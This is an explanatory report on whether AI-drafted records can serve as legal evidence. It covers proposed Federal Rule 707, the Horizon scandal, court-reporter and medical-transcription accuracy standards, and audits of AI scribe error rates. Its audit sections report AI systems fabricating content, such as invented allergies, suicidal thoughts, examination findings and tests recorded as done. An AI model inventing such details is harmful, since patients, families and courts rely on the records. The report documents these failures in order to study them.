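The definition of AI is a smaller obstacle, because a judge could fairly easily read it to include a scribe. The draft borrows the definition from a 2020 statute, which describes a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A visit note is not obviously a prediction, recommendation or decision, but the definition concerns what a system can do, and the language model in a scribe works by predicting text. The draft note also cites further wording in the statute, under which AI systems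 use models to formulate "options for information or action".

The committee's separate working draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), has a definition that fits generated text better. It covers systems that create "derived synthetic content" and lists text among the examples. But that draft wouldn't help the patient, because it is about whether an item is fake, and a clinic that openly presents its note as the signed product of an AI scribe is telling the truth about what the document is.

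The clinician's signature could take the note out of Rule 707. A clinic would argue that the note is the clinician's own, admissible as a business record, and that the software was only a writing aid. If the court accepts that, the judge won't apply the tests in the draft note. If it rejects the argument because the clinician hadn't read the line, the line may be neither a person's statement nor the equivalent of expert testimony. The low standard of Rule 901(b)(9) would then be the main check on it.

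A judge could still use the tests. A patient could reasonably challenge a business record as untrustworthy by asking about validation, deletion and access, but the burden would then be on the patient, whereas Rule 707 would put it on the clinic.

### Arguments over the rule

The legal website LexVisio (2026) reports that the American Bar Association opposes Rule 707 as redundant, arguing that the existing rules for experts can already handle sophisticated computer analysis. The Justice Department took much the same view and added that the rule addressed speculative future needs. The committee replies that Rule 702 leaves a gap for output offered without an expert. That reply is persuasive about the text of the rule, but it is less clear how often parties use the gap.

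The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has heard conflicting accounts of whether parties already offer AI evidence without an expert. The packet for its January 15, 2026 hearing includes testimony from a witness who had found no case in which a party offered a generative AI system's conclusions that way. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts could be right, since facial recognition is AI but doesn't generate text, and much of what happens in criminal cases never appears in a published opinion. AI-drafted records are also easy to miss, because a police report written with software looks like any other, and if neither lawyer notices a problem with it, a search of case law won't find it.

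The committee has held back its deepfake rule partly because a survey found few cases. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed 931 judges, and only 15 had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The survey counts challenges, so it too would miss evidence that nobody questioned.

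Most commenters thought the original phrase "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, pointed out that taken literally it covers a computer printout (WLF, 2026). Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The committee chose "artificial intelligence". For summaries, Roth's wording might have been better in one respect, because it depends on what the output is rather than what kind of system made it. But it would lead to disputes over whether "thumb spica applied" is a conclusion or a report.

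The Washington Legal Foundation also warned in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the rule would let in more unreliable evidence. A rule that explains how to offer AI output without an expert might seem to invite the practice. Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this". To address this concern, the May revision normally requires an expert. Some commenters wanted to require one every time, while others thought unbiased validation tests should be enough. Expense matters because a hospital system can pay for an expert in a malpractice case, but a tenant or a small clinic may not be able to.

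Another dispute is whether the rule should use Rule 702's wording or set separate standards for machines. One argument for separate standards, included in the January hearing packet, is that Rule 702 was written for human experts and judges should not have to adapt it to models and algorithms. The committee worries that AI evidence would then face one set of requirements when an expert testifies and a different set when no expert does. As a compromise, it kept Rule 702's wording in the rule and put the machine-specific questions in the note.

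After a judge admits evidence, the jury still has to decide how much to believe it. Lawyers for Civil Justice asks whether the other side can test machine-generated evidence properly with no expert on the stand, a problem that no admissibility test can fix. The committee concedes the point. In its draft note, it says that the opposing party could bring in its own expert or show that the system has given inconsistent answers, and it suggests that judges warn juries not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. An AI-drafted record is somewhat easier to test, because the other side can question the clinician or officer who signed it.

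### England and Wales: from certificates to a presumption

English law used to have a special test for computer evidence but has since abandoned it. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer-produced document could be used in a criminal trial as evidence of the facts stated in it only if the party offering it proved two things. The first was that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The second was that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault could not have affected the document. A certificate from someone responsible for the computer could prove both.

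In practice the test was not strict. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for the till rolls, although she was not a computer expert. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 in 1997, arguing that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by people entering the wrong data, which the section did not address. It also thought that as computers grew more complex, it became harder for anyone to certify honestly that one was working, and that a party holding a document from somebody else's computer might have no way to find out. Parliament repealed the section in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, with effect from 2000.

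The courts then fell back on a common-law presumption that a mechanical instrument is working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The presumption had developed for devices such as traffic lights and speedometers, and it now covered computers. If a defendant can point to some evidence of a fault, the prosecution must prove that the computer was working properly, but the defendant has to find that evidence first.

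The Horizon scandal involved an accounting system, supplied by Fujitsu, that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran the branches responsible and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon, most of which the Post Office brought. Lawyers for Seema Misra, one of the sub-postmasters, repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon's faults. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

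In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a civil case brought by 555 claimants, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls, and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". Fujitsu had kept a log of known errors throughout. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose the problems. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

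In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. The ministry suggested that any new rule should exclude everyday digital material, such as text messages and social media posts, because including it could overwhelm the courts. The call did not change the law, and the House of Lords was still debating the subject in March 2026.

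### What Horizon means for generated text

The presumption favoured the organisation that held the error log and put the burden on people who could not see it. A patient or parent who disputes an AI-drafted record may be in the same position if the vendor knows the product's typical mistakes and the council or clinic no longer has the recording. Horizon is good evidence that an organisation's confidence in its own system can't replace disclosure, even after many years of use across thousands of branches.

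The rule on computer evidence was only partly to blame. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty, so nobody tested the computer evidence against them at trial, and the failures of disclosure would have been serious under any rule. It is uncertain how many convictions section 69 would have prevented, since a Fujitsu employee might well have signed the certificate.

Horizon also doesn't show how often AI scribes are wrong. It was an accounting system in which bugs replaced correct figures with wrong ones. A language model can falsely write "thumb spica applied" while the software is working as its makers intended. A presumption that the machine was in order could therefore be correct and still give no reason to believe the note. Bringing back section 69 would not help much either, because an honest engineer could certify that the scribe was operating properly on the day it recorded a nonexistent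 allergy. It would be more useful to know how often a system in good working order writes something its source does not support, but neither the old test nor the presumption addresses that.

Under section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, an English criminal court can't admit a machine's statement as evidence of a fact if the statement's accuracy depends on information a person supplied, unless someone proves that the information was accurate. This seems to apply to an AI summary of a police interview, although that is an inference. The prosecution would then have to prove that what people said in the interview was right. But the section covers only the information that went into the machine, so its requirement could be met even if a witness truthfully said "brace" and the software wrote "splint".

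Social work records mostly matter in the family courts, where these criminal rules don't apply. The Civil Evidence Act 1995 abolished the exclusion of hearsay in civil cases and lets courts receive the records of a public authority without further proof. The argument is then about how much weight a record deserves. Under the Act, judges are to consider, among other things, whether the original statement was "an edited account" or was made in collaboration with another. Parliament was thinking of people, but a parent's lawyer could make the same point about a meeting note that software condensed and a social worker then corrected.

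## What accuracy do professional transcribers promise?

Evidence law mostly avoids setting a numerical standard for how accurate a record must be, but court reporting and medical transcription both have one. Court reporters take down hearings and depositions word for word, usually on a shorthand machine, and medical transcriptionists type up or correct the notes that clinicians dictate. An AI scribe has to do much the same work before it can summarise, so these standards are a natural place to look for a benchmark.

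### The court reporter's exam

The National Court Reporters Association (NCRA) runs the entry-level American credential. According to NCRA's *Registered Professional Reporter (RPR)*, candidates take three five-minute dictations, have 75 minutes to type up each one, and need 95% accuracy on all three. Gandy and Lincer (2021), in *Review of the National Court Reporters Association Registered Professional Reporter Online Skills*, compared these tests with California's own licensing exam:

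| Test | Words per minute | Words transcribed | Pass mark | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCRA, literary text | 180 | 900 | 95% | 45 |
| NCRA, jury charge | 200 | 1,000 | 95% | 50 |
| NCRA, testimony | 225 | 1,125 | 95% | 57 |
| California, four voices | 200 | 2,000 | 97.5% | 50 |

Texas uses the same three speeds and pass mark as NCRA. Under the grading rules in Texas Courts' *Court Reporters Certification*, each wrong, omitted or added word is one error, and so is "don't" where the speaker said "do not". Graders consider meaning only for a misplaced period, which counts as an error if it materially alters the sense.

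In 2020, only 23% of candidates passed the testimony part of the National Court Reporters Association (NCRA) test, the hardest of its three parts, and 35% passed the jury charge part. A second person rechecks tests that score between 92% and 94%. NCRA lets candidates pass the three parts at different times, while Texas requires them to pass all three together.

The 95% figure is the pass mark for a timed skills test, and its basis is weaker than its wide use suggests. Gandy and Lincer found that NCRA had not tied the test to any study of what the job requires, and the nine licensed reporters in their review thought the test inadequate for entry-level work in California. A working reporter can check the notes and proofread, so a finished transcript should contain far fewer errors, but the test doesn't measure how many. Reporters renew the credential through continuing education, without retaking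 the test.

NCRA's separate realtime exam tests the nearest human equivalent to raw software output. It requires 96% accuracy at 200 words per minute, and candidates can't edit the result, according to NCRA's *Certified Realtime Reporter (CRR)*.

### What certification adds

Congress set no error rate for transcripts of federal court proceedings. Section 753 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*, relies instead on a named person and preserved notes. The reporter swears an oath to do the job faithfully, certifies the original shorthand notes or recording, and files them with the court clerk. The clerk keeps them for at least ten years, and anyone can inspect them for free. Courts treat the reporter's certified transcript as "prima facie" correct, meaning correct unless someone shows otherwise. No other transcript of the proceedings is official.

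Section 753 doesn't require anyone to sample transcripts and count the mistakes. The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, can have reporters' records audited, but the records the statute lists cover fees, expenses, hours and the number of transcripts. In practice, the judge and the lawyers are the most likely to catch an error, since they were in the room and have a reason to object.

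In *United States v. Carter* (1965), a reporter had transcribed part of a detective's testimony as "where Bob". After rereading his notes, he concluded that the detective had said "whereupon". The trial judge said he would tell the jury, refused to declare a mistrial, and allowed more time for closing arguments. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected the claim that the correction violated section 753, because the section's phrase "prima facie" implies that a transcript can be corrected. The reporter could make the correction because he still had his notes and could read them.

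A reporter's live, unedited feed does not have the status of a certified transcript. The federal format rules in the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Transcript Format* require the reporter to label every page as unedited and leave out the certification.

### One missing word

A pass mark of 95% corresponds roughly to a word error rate of 5%. Word error rate is the usual measure of speech-recognition software:

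word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the transcript replaces with another, D is the number it leaves out, I is the number it adds, and N is the number of words spoken. Since added words count as errors, the rate can go above 100%.

Suppose a patient makes a 100-word statement that includes "I did not take the tablets", and the transcript drops "not". Then S and I are 0, D is 1 and N is 100, so the word error rate is 1%. That would pass every exam in the table, even though the transcript now reads "I did take the tablets". A transcript of the same statement that dropped "the" four times would have an error rate of 4% but wouldn't mislead anyone.

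Word error rate gives every word equal weight, which makes it easy to calculate and fairly objective. It works well for comparing two speech-recognition systems on the same audio, but it is a poor guide to whether a doctor can safely rely on a particular page.

### How medical transcription weights errors

The Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity (AHDI), which represents medical transcriptionists and scribes, scores errors by the harm they could do. Its *Healthcare Documentation Quality Assessment and Management Best Practices* (2025) deducts three points for a critical error, meaning one that could affect the patient's safety or treatment, billing, privacy compliance or a legal case. Examples include the wrong drug or dose, "left" for "right", and "negative" for "positive". The deduction is one point for a noncritical error, which damages the document without changing its meaning,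 and at most half a point for a minor slip, with no deduction for some. AHDI recommends a minimum score of 98 out of 100.

The missing "not" is a critical error, so the patient's statement would score 97 and fail. The transcript that omits "the" four times could lose no points if the reviewer treated the omissions as minor errors and used them only for feedback.

AHDI also allows a second scoring method, which can reverse that result. The reviewer divides the error points by the number of lines in the sample, multiplies by 100 and subtracts the answer from 100. One critical error in a 100-line document still gives 97. In a 206-line document it gives about 98.5, which passes. With a threshold of 98, any document of 150 lines or more can contain a reversed diagnosis and still pass. AHDI acknowledges this drawback but defends the method as a fairer measure of transcriptionists' skill when some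 get long documents and others short ones. That is a reasonable way to assess an employee, but the next doctor can't tell from the score whether the document is safe to use. The trade magazine For The Record quotes a specialist who noticed vendors reporting scores of 99.2 and 99.7, which nobody can get by subtracting whole points from 100.

A quality assurance specialist, usually an experienced transcriptionist, compares the document with the audio if it is available. For new employees, the specialist reviews every document before it enters the medical record. After that the organisation checks a random sample, for example documents whose record numbers end in 5 or 3. AHDI's *Healthcare Documentation Specialist Quality Review* (2025), a model policy for hospitals, suggests monthly samples. Someone who fails gets feedback and may go back to having all their work reviewed, with formal counselling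 if the errors continue. The clinician corrects the document, using an addendum if they have already signed it. AHDI also recommends that reviewers sometimes score the same documents separately to see whether they agree.

These are an association's recommendations, and employers can change the categories and thresholds. The Joint Commission (2022), which accredits American hospitals, has said that ongoing quality assurance is critical to keeping transcription from harming patients, but it took its specific recommendations from the industry.

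Some of AHDI's rules apply well to the AI errors that Fox and colleagues found. AHDI counts failing to follow a spoken instruction, such as "go back up and delete the procedure", as a critical error. The AI made much the same mistake when a clinician took back the thumb splint, although the clinician was talking to a patient rather than instructing a typist. Another critical error is failing to flag a contradiction, such as when a patient reports weakness but the note later records "normal strength". The splint note contradicted itself in a similar way.

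AHDI also tells transcriptionists to leave a blank when they can't make out a word, and never to guess: "An accurate report is more important than a complete report." When the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, the AI scribe wrote down an aspirin allergy. A transcriptionist who followed AHDI's rule would have left a blank, which the clinician would have had to fill in before signing.

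### How good is speech recognition now?

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software and Professional Transcriptionists* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) measured errors in 217 dictated notes at three stages. The software's raw text had 7.4 errors per 100 words. The rate fell to 0.4 after a transcriptionist corrected the text and to 0.3 after the clinician reviewed and signed it, but 42% of the signed notes still contained at least one error.

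Today's software makes fewer errors than the dictation software in that study, so the 7.4 figure is out of date, but the division of labour is still relevant. The transcriptionist removed about 95% of the errors, leaving few for the clinician to find. A clinic that replaces dictation with an AI scribe usually has no transcriptionist, so the clinician has to do both jobs. How much clinician review improves AI drafts is a separate question.

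Accuracy also depends heavily on the audio. For Canary-Qwen, a speech-recognition model released in July 2025, the chip maker NVIDIA reported a word error rate of about 1.6% on clearly read audiobooks and about 10% on recordings of meetings, where people interrupt each other and sit at different distances from the microphone. The model would easily beat the pass mark for human reporters on the audiobooks but miss it on the meetings. Clinics and courtrooms sound more like meetings, though a courtroom with a microphone for each speaker should be easier to transcribe. Neither figure was measured in a clinic or courtroom, and newer models may do better.

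Accuracy can depend as much on who is speaking as on the room. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial systems on interviews and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are now obsolete, but a better average doesn't prove that the gap has closed. An organisation that serves people with many accents can't tell from one overall figure how accurately the software transcribes each accent.

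Older speech-recognition software mostly misheard words, but newer systems can also invent them. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran more than 13,000 short clips through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. When the researchers reran the problem clips in December 2023, most of the inventions had disappeared, so the study is weak evidence of how often current products invent text. It still shows that a system with a low word error rate can produce fluent, false sentences.

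Recent evidence from courtrooms is mostly anecdotal. 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says* describes a July 2026 footnote by Paul Felix, an Indiana appeals judge, who wrote that an official trial transcript contained errors that looked like the work of generative AI. He reminded the court reporter that proofreading was part of the job. The transcript attributed statements by the prosecution and the defendant to the wrong people, including the trial judge and the bailiff, according to *The Attribution Error an Indiana Judge Flagged* (2026), a blog post from Prevail, which sells transcription technology. Word error rate normally counts only errors in the words, so a transcript with every word right would score 0% even if it attributed statements to the wrong speakers.

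### Can an AI transcript be the official record?

Courts and legislatures differ on this, and their answers depend on the type of proceeding and on whether a person checks the text.

The most permissive recent decision is the Supreme Court of Texas' *In re Patrick Hughey* (December 4, 2026). Hughey was suing a construction company for wrongful termination, and his lawyer recorded a deposition over Zoom. A company called Skribe transcribed the video using speech-to-text software, with help from a human transcriptionist who was not a certified court reporter. The witness then corrected and certified the transcript. The construction company argued that Texas law required a certified reporter, though it never claimed the transcript was inaccurate. The trial court agreed with the company and threw the transcript out.

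The Supreme Court of Texas reversed that ruling. When no stenographer takes down a deposition, the parties can produce a transcript from the recording by "any reliable means of their choosing". An opponent who objects must show that the method or the transcript is unreliable, and the trial court can then order a certified reporter to transcribe the deposition again. A lawyer who knowingly or recklessly uses a materially wrong transcript faces severe sanctions.

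The decision concerns only depositions, not the official record of a trial, and the court expressly declined to say whether Skribe's method was reliable. At least two people had also reviewed the text. Putting the burden on the objector is fairly reasonable here because the objector can play the video and point to the mistakes, but that reasoning fails for an AI-drafted note whose recording is gone.

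Other proposals and orders put more weight on human checking:

- A draft bill from the Minnesota Legislative Coordinating Commission would ban AI tools from creating the official verbatim record unless the state supreme court had set rules for human oversight. If the AI text and the human-verified record disagreed, the human-verified record would prevail.
- A court order in a child custody case, quoted by Spill, lets parties who need them have machine-generated transcripts for information only. Nobody can rely on one unless all the parties agree and the court issues a further order. The order describes the software as improving but says that it "often produces meaningful inaccuracies", and warns that readers, particularly people who aren't parties to the case, could misunderstand what happened.
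- In North Dakota, a proposal to allow speech-recognition transcripts drew opposition from the state's court reporters and from every district judge in three judicial districts, Government Technology reports. The opponents submitted two transcripts of the same 2024 hearing, one by a certified reporter and one by software.

Federal law leaves some room for new technology. Section 753 allows shorthand, sound recording "or any other method", subject to the Judicial Conference's regulations and the judge's approval. The U.S. Courts policy manual currently lists two methods, a court reporter or electronic sound recording. A reporter could probably use software to produce a draft, but a person has to certify the transcript whatever the method.

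Court reporters, who have jobs to lose, oppose going further. NCRA's board adopted a position in February 2026 that AI can't create and preserve the record as well as a trained, certified person, according to the Journal of Court Reporting's *NCRA Board of Directors adopts new AI position statement* (2026). Their interest doesn't make them wrong, and the North Dakota judges had no jobs at stake. But comparing software with a certified reporter assumes that a reporter is available. When none is, an imperfect transcript backed by a recording is much better than no transcript. California Courts Newsroom's *Thousands of California court hearings had no transcript* (2026) describes thousands of hearings and trials a day with no stenographer, which can leave people who can't afford to hire one without the record they need to appeal. In August 2026 the state's supreme court ordered courts to record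 those proceedings and provide transcripts.

### What carries over to summaries

Much of AHDI's approach would work for AI-drafted records with little change. A clinic could draw a random sample of notes, have someone check them against the recordings, and count an invented allergy as far worse than a clumsy sentence. It could check every note from a new product at first, as it would for a new transcriptionist, and again whenever the vendor changed the language model. AHDI already recommends quality checks on patient documentation "regardless of how it was created". To judge whether individual notes are safe, the clinic should fail any note with a critical error, regardless of its length.

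Certification by a named person is a weaker safeguard for AI drafts than for court transcripts. The court reporter who certifies a transcript listened to every word to write it down, and the original notes remain available. The clinician or officer who signs an AI draft was also present, but was busy treating a patient or making an arrest, and may have no notes except the draft.

Word error rate does not work for summaries. If an AI scribe turns a 2,000-word consultation into a 200-word note, at least 1,800 of the spoken words are missing, so the word error rate is at least 90% even if the note is excellent. The formula counts every departure from the original wording as an error, but several quite different summaries of the same visit can all be good, so their faithfulness has to be measured in other ways.

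Any word missing from a transcript is an omission, and a reviewer can find it by playing the audio. A summary leaves things out on purpose, so the audio alone can't show whether an omission is an error. A reviewer can hear that the patient mentioned both chest pain and a grandchild's soccer match, but needs medical judgement to say which one the note had to include. Transcriptionists never had to make that choice, so their standards have no rule for grading it.

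## How often are AI-drafted records wrong?

Researchers who audit AI scribes have had to decide for themselves which missing details count as errors, and their results vary widely. Reported rates of fabrication in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. Some studies give the share of sentences that are wrong, while others give the share of notes with at least one error, which will usually be much higher.

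Nearly all the evidence comes from medicine. There is one official figure for asylum interviews and no reliable figure for police reports or social work records.

### Three scribes and 142 consultations

The audit by Fox and colleagues that found the thumb splint is also the most detailed. The three scribes produced 565 notes from the 142 consultations in the summer of 2026, because one of them wrote each note in two formats. Fifty-seven of the consultations were recordings of British GPs with actors as patients, and 45 were simulated American clinic visits. The team wrote the other 40, including 30 with planted details that scribes tend to get wrong.

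Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 then searched every note 12 times. In each of the first 11 searches it looked for one kind of mistake, such as a wrong dose, and in the last it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and set aside more than half as unimportant. Two models, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reviewed the remaining 5,898. Both had the full note and transcript and were told to reject a proposed error if there was any defensible reason to. A third model settled disagreements. Of the 5,898 reviewed, 618 were accepted as errors, about one in ten.

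Those 618 errors were in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The scribes had no access to patient records, whereas a clinic's own system would often supply the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of notes had an error. The 618 also include duplicates, because two searches could find the same mistake. There were between 265 and 529 distinct errors, depending on how the researchers grouped them.

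Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which errors the models had accepted. One, a physician and an author of the study, agreed with 20 of 21 accepted errors. The other, who had no part in the study, agreed with 12 of 12. That suggests few false alarms, but the clinicians also thought all 13 of the rejected errors they saw were real. The models may therefore have rejected real errors, in which case more than 31.3% of the notes contained errors. Clinicians may also tend to agree when they are shown a possible error. The study can't rule this out, because the two clinicians disagreed with only one of the 46 possible errors they saw.

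The 31.3% is therefore the rate under a strict standard. Given a more lenient instruction, the same model flagged nearly every note in a sample. The rate also depends on the mix of consultations. Errors appeared in 43% of the notes from the British recordings but only 17% of those from the scenarios the team wrote, so the traps planted in the scenarios did not inflate the total. The rates for the three products ranged from 21% to 42%, but they can't be compared fairly because one product received transcripts and the other two worked from audio.

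Fox and his co-authors work at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI and benefits from alarming error rates. But they used none of the company's commercial products in the study, and they published the transcript evidence for every error so that others can check it.

The table shows some of the main types of error. The second-to-last column better shows how widespread each error was, because one conversation can produce several findings.

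| Type of error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 33 | Ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, became nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A man who gave his name as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman" |
| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | The note gave the advice but not the illness it was for (one product only) |
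| Invented calendar dates | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" became mid-morning on a particular day in August |
| Examination recorded for a remote consultation | 42 | 10 | The clinician said they couldn't examine the patient, and the note had examination findings for a rash |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | An ECG that the patient still had to book went down as performed |
| Options recorded as prescriptions | 14 | 4 | The clinician offered a choice of two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed |

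Some of the medication errors are easy to miss because the incorrect instruction looks normal. A clinician told one patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note listed 500 mg four times a day, half the maximum the clinician had stated.

The examinations are a different sort of mistake, because the scribe recorded what a patient said about their body as something a clinician saw. These ten consultations don't give an error rate, because nobody had labelled which of the others took place by telephone, so the number of calls the scribes handled correctly is unknown.

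All the consultations were in English, and the study did not measure how many of the errors a clinician would have caught before signing. It also had no clinician-written notes for comparison, so it can't show whether the scribes did worse than clinicians.

### Audits by doctors

In the other main audits, doctors looked for the errors. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) used scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher read the patient's part and a medical resident (a doctor in training) read the physician's, while one of two commercial scribes recorded them. The residents then reviewed the 44 draft notes and found 127 errors, an average of nearly three per note. The errors were in 31 of the notes (70%).

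The test conditions were easier than those in a real clinic. A senior physician had edited the scripts for clarity, and the same two researchers played all the patients. Real patients vary much more in how they speak, which could easily make the notes worse. Forty-four notes from 11 scripts are also too few to estimate an error rate precisely, and the products have probably changed since.

Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Biro and colleagues point out that omissions may be the hardest errors for a clinician to notice. A wrong drug name is visible in the draft, but to notice that one is missing, the clinician has to remember it, perhaps after seeing several more patients.

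Taylor and colleagues' *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) provides the best evidence from real visits. In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and judged the quality of 356 of them. They reported omissions in 18% of these, fabrications in 11.5%, and real remarks that the scribe wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. About a third of the judged notes lost points for at least one problem.

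The physicians also rated, from 0 to 5, how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. In 19 notes, or 5.3%, at least one error scored 4 or 5. One note wrongly listed the patient as having diabetes, and another included a mistaken instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin. A third left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed.

These figures are probably too low. The physicians had volunteered to try the scribe, and they judged the notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. If a note omitted something the physician had also forgotten, nobody would have counted the error. The physicians also reviewed fewer than 5% of the notes, and most did not complete the 20 reviews the project team had asked for.

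This pilot and the study by Fox and colleagues counted different things under different rules, so the third of notes found here does not confirm their 31.3%. The omission figures are closer to comparable because both studies give the share of notes with at least one omission, which was 18% at Davis and 15.4% in the three-product audit.

In a study by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), which Fox and colleagues describe as vendor-affiliated, fifty doctors checked 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models. They found that 1.47% of these sentences contained fabrications and that the notes omitted information from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the doctors considered 44% of the fabrications significant, meaning that they could affect the patient's diagnosis or management. The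 notes came from 18 experimental configurations, so the percentages don't describe any single product that a clinic could buy.

The 1.47% rate is per sentence, so it may not be far better than the others. Suppose a note has 20 sentences, and each independently has a 1.47% chance of containing a fabrication. The chance that the note contains at least one fabrication is then 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 26%. The chance that it contains at least one significant fabrication is about 12%. Errors probably cluster in some notes, which would make both figures somewhat lower.

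None of these audits counts mistakes made during the conversation itself. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes, such as leaving out a patient's comment that they didn't hear very well. One scribe carried 11 of the mistakes into its notes, and the other 12. Mistakes in interpreting the patient's words reached the notes most often, in 8 of 10 cases for one scribe and all 10 for the other.

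Even in health care, the evidence has large gaps. *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and elsewhere, found no studies of AI-generated clinical notes or letters in dentistry. Another review, cited in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, covered 30 studies of medical summarisation. Only two had tested a system on data from an institution or population that was not involved in its development.

### Social work

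The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews in 17 councils, published in February 2026, are good evidence that AI errors reach the files of children and adults in care. They can't show how often this happens, because the researchers asked people about their experience and did not compare records with recordings.

Besides the invented report of suicidal thoughts, the interviews turned up wrong names and irrelevant chat. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes a social worker who had seen a child's file that contained wrong names or someone talking about their cat. In CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, described a record that covered the weather or somebody's pets when the social worker needed it to explain that the parents' arguments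 were distressing the child. One social worker said the way her tool referred to children was "horrific", and she spent a lot of time rewriting its wording.

None of the social workers said that uncorrected errors had got into their own records, but several worried about errors they were seeing in their colleagues' work. The two accounts conflict unless the people who agreed to an interview are unusually careful.

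Bruff said it was hard to estimate how often errors occur because councils evaluate the tools separately and mostly measure the time saved. Some councils had done thorough evaluations, but many could not afford to. Parker, an associate director at the institute, writes that there are no independent, systematic evaluations of the different tools, so councils can't tell which is most accurate. She also acknowledges that the tools, used responsibly, might produce records as good as a stretched social worker's own notes, or better.

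### Police reports

No published study appears to measure how often AI-drafted police reports are wrong. Criminologist Ian Adams studied Axon's Draft One at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, but he compared how long officers took to file reports, according to Techdirt. Axon has said that its own tests found no statistically significant racial differences in the completeness, consistency or wording of Draft One's output, but a tool can treat two groups alike and still be inaccurate for both. Axon promised a fuller report in 2024, which the Park Record, a local newspaper, could not find in 2025.

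In the best-known example, from Heber City, Utah, a draft police report said an officer had turned into a frog. The software had picked up Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and included it in the account of the incident. Sergeant Rick Keel described the report to FOX 13 News in December 2025 for *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*.

The details of this story are uncertain. According to the Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), the city's police chief told the council about a report involving a frog in late October, before his department's trial began. He had heard about it from his son-in-law, an officer in West Jordan, and thought the film was *Harry Potter*. There may have been two such reports, or one whose details changed as the story was retold. Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated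 A Cop Into A Frog* attributes the error to Draft One, but FOX 13 News did not say which of the two products on trial had written the draft.

If the story is broadly right, the error was a distortion, since the dialogue was on the audio. Any officer who read the draft would have removed the mention of the frog. A crime drama playing in the background would be more dangerous. If a character says he has a gun, the draft might attribute the line to the man on the sofa, and an officer who was watching the man's hands might not be sure that he never said it.

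EFF found that filed reports often don't show which parts the AI wrote, which would make them hard to audit. Researchers could instead run body-camera recordings through the software themselves, as was done with consultations in the medical audits.

### Asylum interviews

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. The interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that technical specialists checked every summary before it was used in the pilot and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The tool worked from finished transcripts, so transcribing audio was not a source of its errors.

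The evaluation is useful because someone looked at every summary, but it does not give the number of summaries, the kinds of error, or how serious an error had to be before the specialists withdrew a summary. A legal opinion on the tools, described by the immigration-law information service EIN, criticises the lack of public information about how the Home Office measured their accuracy.

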